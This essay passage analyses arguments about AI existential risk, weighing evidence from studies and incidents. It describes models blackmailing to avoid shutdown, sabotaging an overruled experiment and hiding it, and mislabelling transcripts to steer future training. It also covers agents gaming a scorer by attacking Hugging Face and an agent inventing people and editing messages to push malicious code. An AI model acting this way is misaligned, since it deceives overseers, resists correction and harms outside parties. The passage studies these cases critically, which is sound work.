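In 2023, people who worried that AI systems would seek power had many arguments but almost no examples. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) searched the literature, compiled a database of evidence and interviewed six researchers who work on the risk. None of the six was a sceptic, yet most called the evidence at least somewhat speculative. Hadshar herself judged it "concerning but inconclusive". She thought nobody could be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

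She found strong evidence of specification gaming, where a system does what its objective literally rewards instead of what its designers meant. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat race, and the agent drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing. She found weaker evidence that systems learn goals that match the intended ones in training but diverge from them later. Every example of this she found came from a demonstration, like the CoinRun experiment in section 5, rather than a system in real use.

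She found no convincing real-world example of power-seeking itself. Some language models had given answers that suggested a willingness to seek power, but she pointed out that this isn't the same as seeking it, and the models may only have been imitating their training data. She therefore relied on theory, and probably overstated the results. She wrote that Krakovna and Kramar show that agents which learn a goal are likely to seek power, but left out their assumption that every goal compatible with training is equally likely.

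Hadshar suggested that examples of power-seeking were missing because the systems of 2023 weren't capable enough or didn't pursue goals consistently enough. People can use an explanation like this to excuse any lack of evidence, but it also implies that examples should appear as systems improve, so later results can count for or against it.

### An experiment that makes the "if" true

One way to study a conditional is to make its antecedent true and see what happens. Anthropic did this in its "Agentic Misalignment" study of June 2025. Researchers placed AI models in simulated companies, gave them a goal and then introduced a threat to it, such as a plan to shut the model down. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair, and could use this to blackmail him. Models from several companies took harmful actions in such scenarios. *Agentic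 Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other fictional scenarios that involved corporate espionage and murder.

The result refutes the claim that no current model would blackmail a person to protect its goal. But the researchers supplied every part of the "if", so the study can estimate only P(C|A), the chance of blackmail given the scenario, and not P(A), how often a model in ordinary use gets into such a position.

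The "if" also contains more than a goal and a threat. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that, according to the study's own supplementary materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The experiment therefore supports something like "if a model has a goal, somebody threatens it, the model has damaging information about that person and nothing else would work, it will sometimes resort to blackmail". If the model could have argued its case, it might have done that instead.

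Press reports kept some of these conditions and omitted others. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) mentioned the simulated companies, and said that "when faced with sufficient pressure" leading models "will choose to perform harmful actions". That condition adds very little, because "sufficient" pressure is whatever amount produces the harmful action, so the claim would be hard to refute however well models behaved. The headline, which is all that many people read, doesn't mention that the companies were simulated.

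Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in preventing this behaviour. One later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, blackmailed nobody in the original scenario. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose to about 7%, as Lynch and colleagues report. So the reassuring result may have a hidden "if" of its own, namely that the model recognises the test. (Interfering with a model's internals may also change its behaviour in other ways, so the 7% isn't necessarily the rate to expect outside a test.)

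### Can, does and tends to

Three claims about blackmail are easy to confuse:

- A model *can* blackmail people. It has the ability, which a researcher can show by telling it to.
- A model *does* blackmail people under certain conditions, in some percentage of runs.
- A model *tends to* blackmail people. It does so without instructions, across a wide range of situations.

Researchers call what a model is able to do its capability and what it tends to do its propensity. A model can have either without the other. For example, it might be able to stop its operators from shutting it down but never try, or it might try without knowing how.

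The formula from section 1, extended to many situations, links the second claim to the third. To find how often a model blackmails people overall, you multiply the rate in each kind of situation by how common that situation is, and add up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model resorts to blackmail in 80% of runs of a staged scenario, that one in 100,000 of its real tasks is like that scenario, and that it never does so anywhere else. Its overall rate is then 8 in a million. Reporting the 80% as its overall rate would exaggerate by a factor of 100,000. But if people gave it 100 million tasks a year, it would attempt blackmail 800 times a year.

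Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, argue that researchers have often confused these claims. They compare studies of "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

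A study of AI can prompt its own result in a similar way. In one experiment on sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities, researchers told the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues object that the model may simply have been following instructions. In other studies, a model receives two conflicting orders, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and sometimes disobeys the second. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless scenario. If a model wavers in the same way when told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better, its wavering over shutdown may not be evidence that it wants to survive.

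One of the replies they anticipate is that anecdotes are good enough if you worry about the worst case. They answer with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. The player may be cheating or mistaken, and you can't tell which without watching more points. This is right about tendencies, but a single case can still refute a claim that something never happens, and safety engineers often need to know only that it can happen.

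Another reply is that an ability to scheme is dangerous even in a model with no inclination to scheme. Summerfield and colleagues agree that it creates some risk, but think it much less serious, because you can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That helps little if the wrong person is giving the instructions. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failed company asked a model to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, without needing any goal of its own.

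Their contrast between scheming and instruction-following also leaves out part of Stuart Russell's concern. His coffee robot disables a human *because* it is pursuing the goal it was given, so "the model was only trying to complete its task" restates his concern instead of answering it. It is a good answer to the separate claim that models have malign goals nobody gave them.

### Looking for sabotage

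The experiments that Lynch and colleagues published in 2026 illustrate how much "does under these conditions" can differ from "tends to". In one, a model works as a research assistant at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, and the project's leader has overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Eleven other models hid their interference in only 1 of 220 runs, although many of them openly blocked or altered the experiment without permission.

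These results don't show that Gemini tends to sabotage research and the others don't. Lynch and colleagues found the scenario by searching for bad behaviour and adjusting the details, especially against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A similar search against another model might have found a scenario in which that model did worst. The sample is also small. By the 95% intervals they use, a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

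Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. With so few runs, we can infer almost nothing from the difference about whether suspecting a test made it behave worse.

### Labels that change with their consequences

A better-controlled experiment in the same collection made the reviewer at Changing Lanes reconsider whether AI systems want anything (section 7). He writes in a note that "the models" gave a favourable judgement about 74% of the time when an unfavourable judgement would lead to punishment, and 3% of the time when a favourable judgement would.

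In the experiment, models acted as judges. Each read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example by declining to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. The prompts differed in one sentence:

- In the standard version, developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to discourage similar behaviour in future models. A correct label would therefore help to train the refusal away.
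- In the reversed version, developers would use those labelled "compliant" in this way.
- A third version left out the sentence about consequences.

The Changing Lanes note reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time in the standard version and 3.3% in the reversed one, with 90 judgements per version. Other Claude models behaved similarly, but models from other companies were wrong much less often in the standard version, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. The supposed punishment was also a change to the training of future models, not to the transcript's author.

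Because the transcripts stayed the same, the test shows that the stated consequence changed the label. This is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues asked for. The 3.3% doesn't measure honesty, because the truthful label in the reversed version also protected the refusals, so a judge that cared only about protecting them would have answered correctly. The version with no stated consequence is a better baseline. There, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% in the standard version and 16.7% in the reversed one.

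The judges may have given wrong labels because they had to choose between two bad options. Lynch and colleagues tested this by letting them decline to give a label. Claude models then declined in most of their judgements, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time in the standard version.

There is now good evidence for one part of the "if" in arguments about power-seeking: some models choose what to do partly by its expected effects, including effects on the training of later models. This evidence doesn't show whether the models have a lasting goal, because most of it consists of single replies to single prompts. Lynch and colleagues also chose transcripts about subjects that Claude models treat as morally important, which may explain the gap between companies. Many people would sympathise with the aim of preserving an AI's refusal to help with mass surveillance, but developers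 who rely on a judge that mislabels transcripts for this purpose would unknowingly train their models on false information.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had written a scenario that called for the attack. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

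OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and was told it would fail if it used any other method. But the test's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face and gained access to private data and parts of the company's infrastructure. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, though with its filters against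 hacking switched on.

Wijk and colleagues found that, despite the scale of the attack, the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less, because the agents expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. One agent that had coordinated much of the earlier cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the attack produced nothing that would help fool the scorer.

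Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour.

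The attack clearly shows the difference between a conditional rate and an overall one. Of the 533 agents active on the shared message board while the attack was under way, more than 90% joined it. But the total was 700 attackers out of at least 20,000 agents, or at most 3.5%. An agent that found the board would therefore probably join the attack, even though an agent taking the test would probably not attack Hugging Face. The 700 attackers also aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence, because the agents read one another's messages and most were copies of the same model.

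The finding on motive warrants some caution. It relies partly on the agents' chains of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models they were investigating. They noticed no lies, but say they might have missed them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small trials of a way to fool the scorer.

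OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training had produced the behaviour. One would have to answer those questions to get from what the agents did to what they tend to do.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had its own incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. In 10 of the runs (about 8%), agents took a total of 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations outside that network.

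In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. But AISI says that several attempts narrowly failed, and that human vigilance stopped them where no technical barrier reliably would have.

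The 8% is an average over models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. Even the 21% is hard to interpret, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used material an earlier one had left behind.

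The "if" here includes several conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which is not how the public gets these models. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the challenge had no permitted solution. That mistake doesn't explain everything, since in some runs an agent went outside the test even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also can't tell how far the agents believed the people they were deceiving were part of a fictional test.

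Unlike the blackmail study, this test contained no scripted opportunity to do something unethical. AISI set a task, and the agent came up with the deception itself. AISI says this was the first time it had seen such risks appear so clearly "without specific prompting, in the real-world". The result answers only part of the criticism that AISI's own researchers, Summerfield and colleagues, had made a year earlier, because AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

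News reports varied in how much of this they kept. Scientific American reported that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that no agent had escaped from its isolated test computers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), which also covered a second testing organisation's findings, said in the headline that the hacking happened during testing. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* mentioned this only in the article. "Unprompted" is true in the sense that nobody told the agents to attack outsiders. But AISI had prompted them to hack something, and a reader of the headline could easily think they had started hacking while doing an ordinary task such as writing emails.

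AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests, but there has been at least one milder case. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that submitted code to a public software project and, after a maintainer rejected it, published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Which "ifs" are now true

The experiments and incidents together establish some of the antecedents in arguments about catastrophe, but not others:

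| An AI agent... | Has this happened? |
|---|---|
| pursues its task by means its operators didn't allow | Yes, in both incidents |
| tries to deceive people outside the test | Yes, in AISI's runs |
| gains access to systems because it would help with the task | Yes, in the attack on Hugging Face |
| acts to influence how developers train later models | Only in staged experiments |
| harms someone to avoid being shut down | Only in staged experiments |
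| has an aim that outlasts its task | Nobody has shown this |
| pursues power so far that success would disempower humanity | No |

Hadshar's finding that there were no real examples of power-seeking therefore needs updating. She used Carlsmith's definition, which roughly covers an AI system's efforts to gain and keep power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of a problem with its objectives. The agents that broke into Hugging Face plausibly meet it. Their behavior also connects power-seeking with specification gaming, which she assessed separately and already had strong evidence for, because they sought access to other people's computers as a means of gaming the specification. Someone who accepts instrumental convergence would expect this. But it falls far short of what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and evidence for the top rows of the table can't establish the bottom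 one, however much of it there is.

People who expect catastrophe can make a strong case from these events. Hundreds of agents attacked a company just to pass a test, while apparently recognising that they shouldn't, and nobody had to give them a desire for power. Yann LeCun asked why anyone would be so stupid as to build a car without brakes, but even AISI, a competent organisation whose job is to look for such dangers, left out a safeguard. It explained that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

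The staged experiments also add to Grossi's worry, from section 6, about using AI to watch AI. Lynch and colleagues point out that one of their models sabotaged an experiment it objected to, while others mislabelled transcripts to protect refusals they approved of. In a real company, an AI judge that shared another model's objection might not report its sabotage. Nobody has yet seen the two failures occur together.

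The case for reassurance is also stronger than it may look. Both incidents happened in tests that asked agents to hack things, with filters switched off and often with tasks that were impossible or seemed so. Even so, most agents stayed within bounds. The others were trying to get a passing grade, and there is no sign that they sought lasting control over anybody. Hundreds of agents worked together, but they didn't prevent their own runs from ending. Most of those attacking Hugging Face stopped at about the same time on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and the company locked out the rest the next day. Testers can set solvable tasks, restrict internet access and watch agents as they work, and AISI is already making these changes.

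The two readings imply different outcomes once testers have made these changes. If impossible tasks and open networks were the main cause, unsanctioned actions should become rare and stay rare as models improve. If agents overstep mainly because they keep trying until something works, more capable agents should find other ways to overstep, including on tasks they could have completed honestly. In some of AISI's runs, an agent overstepped although it could have solved the challenge properly. Those runs are some evidence for the second explanation, but they are few and come from one challenge.

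## Arguments that advanced AI will not cause catastrophe

Someone who finds the incidents of 2026 less alarming than they first look may conclude that AI will not cause a catastrophe. That conclusion is a prediction with no "if" attached, so it needs evidence of its own. People often confuse it with weaker claims:

- "AI will not cause a catastrophe" is about what will happen.
- "Nobody has shown that AI will cause a catastrophe" is about the evidence so far. It can be true even if a catastrophe is coming.
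- "A catastrophe is too unlikely to act on" compares a probability with the cost of doing something. It can be false even if no catastrophe ever happens.

Suppose one in ten wells in a region is poisonous, and nobody has tested yours. Nobody has shown that your water is dangerous, but there is still a 10% chance that it is. If a chemist runs a test that catches 95% of poisonous wells and gives no false positives, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6%. A lack of evidence of danger is reassuring only if somebody has looked in a way that would probably have found the danger.

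### What "poses" meant in Toronto

On 22 June 2023, four researchers in Toronto debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had helped lead a public call for a pause in AI development, argued for the motion. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

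The speakers understood "poses" differently. On one reading, the motion could be true even if no catastrophe happens, just as a loose paving stone poses a threat to pedestrians even if nobody trips over it. On another reading, the motion means that a catastrophe is likely, or that somebody has demonstrated the danger. In interviews that the Canadian outlet The Hub recorded before the debate, Bengio said that researchers might need a few years or several decades to find what is still missing for human-level AI, and asked, "Can we take a chance?" He was treating the motion as a claim about a possibility serious enough to prepare for.

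Mitchell argued that there was no scientific evidence of an existential threat, according to Video Highlight's video summary, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*. But she told The Hub that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. Her claim that nobody has demonstrated the danger and Bengio's claim that nothing rules out a catastrophe could both be true.

The motion also gave no date for the threat. One that arrived in 2150 would make the motion true, yet the speakers spent much of their time on how soon anyone could build superhuman AI and whether language models would lead to it. They also argued about regulation and which of AI's problems deserve attention first, though someone can believe AI poses an existential threat and still oppose a particular law.

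In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023), who said he sided with Bengio and Tegmark, compared the four speakers' positions in a table. He listed 10–50% as Bengio's estimate of the probability of an existential risk. Bengio replied in a comment that the figure was for superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands at a workshop where most people knew little about AI safety. Von Wendt had mistaken an estimate of the antecedent for an estimate of the catastrophe. If superhuman AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe (an invented figure), his table would overstate the risk tenfold.

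LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. Mitchell declined to give a number. A probability of 1 in 100 million needs a lot of evidence. You could reach it with four independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times, but you would need evidence for each failure rate and for the safeguards' independence.

You would also have to be extremely sure of the argument itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it contains a mistake, and that the true risk is 1% if it does. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, which is 10,000 times what the argument implies. A risk of that size could justify precautions, by the expected-cost argument in section 3.

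### Who has to prove what?

Tegmark asked his opponents for extraordinary evidence that AI is not a threat, according to Video Highlight. A commenter under von Wendt's post complained that he had reversed the burden of proof. Another speaker, apparently LeCun, said that nobody could disprove the disaster scenarios but that the risk was negligible.

Someone also brought up the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot in space, which he used to argue that people who make an untestable claim can't demand that others disprove it. A speaker in Toronto replied that, unlike with the teapot, there is clear evidence in the case of AI, because its abilities have been improving. This improvement is a good reason not to dismiss superhuman AI as a fantasy, but it is weaker evidence of catastrophe, which also depends on what such a system would do and whether people could stop it.

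A burden of proof is a rule about what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. A court acquits a defendant whose guilt is in doubt, but the acquittal isn't evidence that somebody else committed the crime. Different decisions call for different rules. Tegmark pointed out to The Hub that drug companies must persuade regulators that a medicine is safe before they can sell it. Someone can want the same rule for powerful AI without believing that most untested AI systems or medicines are deadly.

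In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Starting from worry is reasonable when deciding whether to take precautions, but it doesn't support a prediction of catastrophe. Likewise, Mitchell could reasonably reject the motion because nobody had proved it. But she needed evidence to predict that AI will not cause a catastrophe, regardless of who had the burden of proof on the motion.

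### How the audience voted

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end of the evening, so people voted by email. Von Wendt first reported that support had fallen to 61%, but a commenter later gave the official result as 64% for and 36% against. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

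The side that won had the support of barely more than a third of the voters. The swing doesn't show much either. If 1,000 people had voted by email, chance alone could easily have moved the result by about three points either way, and the people who replied may not have been typical. The vote also doesn't show how many supporters thought a catastrophe was likely and how many thought it was only possible.

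LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. In von Wendt's table, LeCun accepts that superhuman AI is possible in the foreseeable future but expects people to control it, while Mitchell expects AI to remain less capable than humans for a long time. In the terms of section 1, Mitchell gives a low P(A) and LeCun a low P(H|A). A listener could combine these reasons, but each speaker relied mainly on one. Mitchell's main reason would no longer apply if somebody built superhuman AI soon.

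### Conditions behind the reassurance

LeCun told The Hub that making AI safe is an engineering problem, and that asking how to do it before anybody has designed human-level AI is like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. If people couldn't make human-level AI safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". This prediction is more explicit than his question in section 4 about why anyone would build a car without brakes.

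LeCun's evidence was that people have abandoned dangerous technologies before. In the 1950s they seriously considered nuclear-powered cars, and the American government paid for work on a nuclear-powered rocket. He said people stopped these projects because of radiation and the spread of nuclear material. The examples show that people sometimes give up a promising technology for safety, but the dangers of radiation were already well known, whereas an AI system could seem safe in tests and become dangerous later.

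LeCun also said that today's language models are "intrinsically unsafe". He wasn't worried about them because he didn't believe that making them bigger would produce human-level intelligence, and he bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. He had a safer design in mind and said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried", though he had just admitted that nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works".

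LeCun's confidence therefore depends on at least two conditions: that developers abandon language models before the models become dangerous, and that the replacement is as controllable as he hopes. By LeCun's own account, someone who thinks language models will reach human-level intelligence has reason to worry. The deadline for his bet is mid-2028, and language models have already taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

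The two sides also treated future safety work differently. LeCun denied that there was an existential threat because he expected engineers to solve the problem, while Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that they would solve it. Similarly, people in a city with clean water can truthfully say that they won't get cholera, but the engineers who treat the water still have to think of cholera as a threat.

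Mitchell made her prediction for different reasons. She told The Hub that society's institutions and technologies form layers of complexity that protect it from sudden shocks. She considered misuse by malicious people the only plausible route to an existential catastrophe, and didn't believe that AI would give them an important new way to destroy humanity. Resilience does give reason to expect most disasters to stop short of extinction, but how reassuring it is depends on how severe the shock is and how many layers it damages at once.

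Mitchell had good grounds for criticising a famous example of AI deception. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker. Mitchell found that a human had guided the model with prompts, suggested using such a worker and typed everything in. Her finding removed one piece of evidence for autonomous deception, but it couldn't show that later systems would never deceive people on their own initiative. One of AISI's agents did so in 2026, as section 9 described.

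### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed this argument and two others from interviews, articles and blogs. (One of the seven works for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads.)

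In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. If it has these effects, it distracts people from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both investment and worry. They also note that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks. They accept that there may be some trade-offs.

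A defender can reply that steady interest doesn't rule out distraction, because people might have paid more attention to present harms if nobody had talked about extinction. In the Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the best reasons to expect a trade-off. Governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year, and a rule against one danger can make another harder to address. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent a rogue AI but also make AI less transparent or protect monopolies.

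Even if concern about an AI catastrophe distracts people from other problems, a catastrophe could still happen. A hurricane warning can distract a town from repairing its roads even when the warning is correct. The distraction argument depends on an unstated condition, that a catastrophe is unlikely enough for the attention it gets to do more good elsewhere.

Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritizing extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment makes belief in God rational however improbable God is. They are right to raise this problem of enormous losses, which section 3 discusses. But they give no figure for the probability of extinction, and "extremely unlikely" is too vague to settle how much to spend. They accept continued research on existential risk but oppose making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

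### Is human weakness the real danger?

Another argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, greed and poor foresight. On this view, we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or a takeover by AI.

The hidden conditional is that if people correct ordinary failings, they will also prevent the extraordinary disasters. Swoboda and colleagues object that several research groups could each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when someone combines their results. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate, or combining results without considering the risks, is itself a human failing. Swoboda and colleagues see merit in this reply, but say that it makes the argument trivial, because almost any harm from technology involves a human failing if you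 trace it back far enough.

Even if human failings were necessary for every AI catastrophe, it would not follow that tackling them is enough. A necessary condition can be impractical to remove, as oxygen is for fires in a city. People would have to be able to reduce the relevant failings far enough and soon enough. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that they can, partly because leading researchers disagree so widely about the risk that some of them must be badly wrong. They add that we may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

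A more modest version of the argument avoids these objections. Careful testing and good security reduce both everyday harms and some routes to catastrophe, so they are worth having whichever side is right about superintelligence. This is a good reason to start with ordinary safety measures, but it does not establish how much risk would remain.

### Will people stop in time?

The last of the three arguments is that AI would have to pass a series of checkpoints before it could destroy humanity, and that people could step in at each one. The psychologist Steven Pinker said the way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody can switch off is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice a machine that threatened humanity and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk from AI himself, mainly through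 misuse.

Richards and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that somebody builds a superintelligence, and that extinction is "not an impossibility". But AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so they think a superintelligence would try to preserve us. It could do without us only if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories. They expect such an economy to take a long time to build, "with each major step serving as a natural checkpoint for human intervention". Building autonomous weapons of mass destruction would be another checkpoint. They therefore think "we will know in advance" when the danger is becoming credible.

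They also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction, although many of the victims were more intelligent than plants. This is a good counterexample, but it isn't very reassuring, because it shows that one form of life can help destroy many others without intelligence or hostility.

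A machine that depended on people would not necessarily treat them well. If it needed them to run power stations, it would have a reason to keep them alive for that long, but it might also have a reason to control them. Richards and colleagues allow that a superintelligence might manipulate people into building things that serve its goals. They recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation and developing tools against it, as people already do with phishing emails. These measures would help against present systems, but the two sides disagree about whether they would work against a superintelligence.

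Swoboda and colleagues extract from the argument the conclusion that humans *are able* to prevent a catastrophe. Predicting that there will be no catastrophe also requires a hidden conditional, that if warning signs appear, people will use this ability in time. They must recognise the signs, agree to stop, and stop early enough. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 70% and 90%, each given the ones before (invented figures), people get through a checkpoint safely only about 57% of the time. More checkpoints give more chances to succeed, unless they all fail for the same reason, like the layers of protection in section 6.

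Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. They argue that such a system could make money on financial markets, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They consider earlier checkpoints more promising, but new abilities can appear unexpectedly and developers understand little about how their models work. They also note that no leading lab joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023, and take this as a sign that labs wouldn't act responsibly when more was at stake.

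Defenders have a good answer to each point. The claims about what a superintelligence would do are themselves conditional. They follow fairly naturally from the definition of superintelligence, but they don't show that people would let a system reach that level without noticing. Companies that refused to pause in 2023 had seen little direct evidence of danger, so their refusal is weaker evidence of what they would do after a serious warning.

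Since then there have been some real warnings, and the response has been mixed. OpenAI slowed down for a time in 2026, while Anthropic dropped its promise to pause (see section 3). It would be much harder for competing companies to all stop for good and lose a great deal by doing so.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who doubt that probabilities of AI catastrophe have any basis, set out their own view of the future in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI will be unimportant. They use the phrase to describe present AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it. The prediction depends on two main conditions.

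One argument is that AI will be adopted slowly. After somebody invents a method, others have to turn it into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to reorganise production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest economic effects to take decades too, with adoption slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Slow adoption would give people time to find and fix faults.

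The other condition is that people stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, using familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They argue that a system that behaved dangerously would fail at small tasks before anybody trusted it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it.

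History supports the condition about adoption well, at least for hospitals, banks and factories. But adoption by customers can't protect against a system that is dangerous before its developer releases it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were mostly copies of an unreleased model. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that nobody had put those agents in charge of anything critical, and that testers responded by tightening their controls, much as one would expect with a normal technology.

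In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points of agreement with several of the people behind AI 2027. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody develops "strong" artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if people developed and deployed it in the near future. The two groups therefore share an important conditional and disagree mainly about its antecedent, including how soon strong AGI will arrive.

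The conditions that "AI as Normal Technology" relies on would be in doubt if organisations handed over dangerous decisions to AI within months, or if control methods that worked on one generation of models repeatedly failed on the next. The evidence could also be mixed. Ordinary businesses might adopt AI slowly while AI companies quickly automated their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be right about the pace of adoption, but slow adoption outside AI companies would no longer be a good reason to expect people to keep control.
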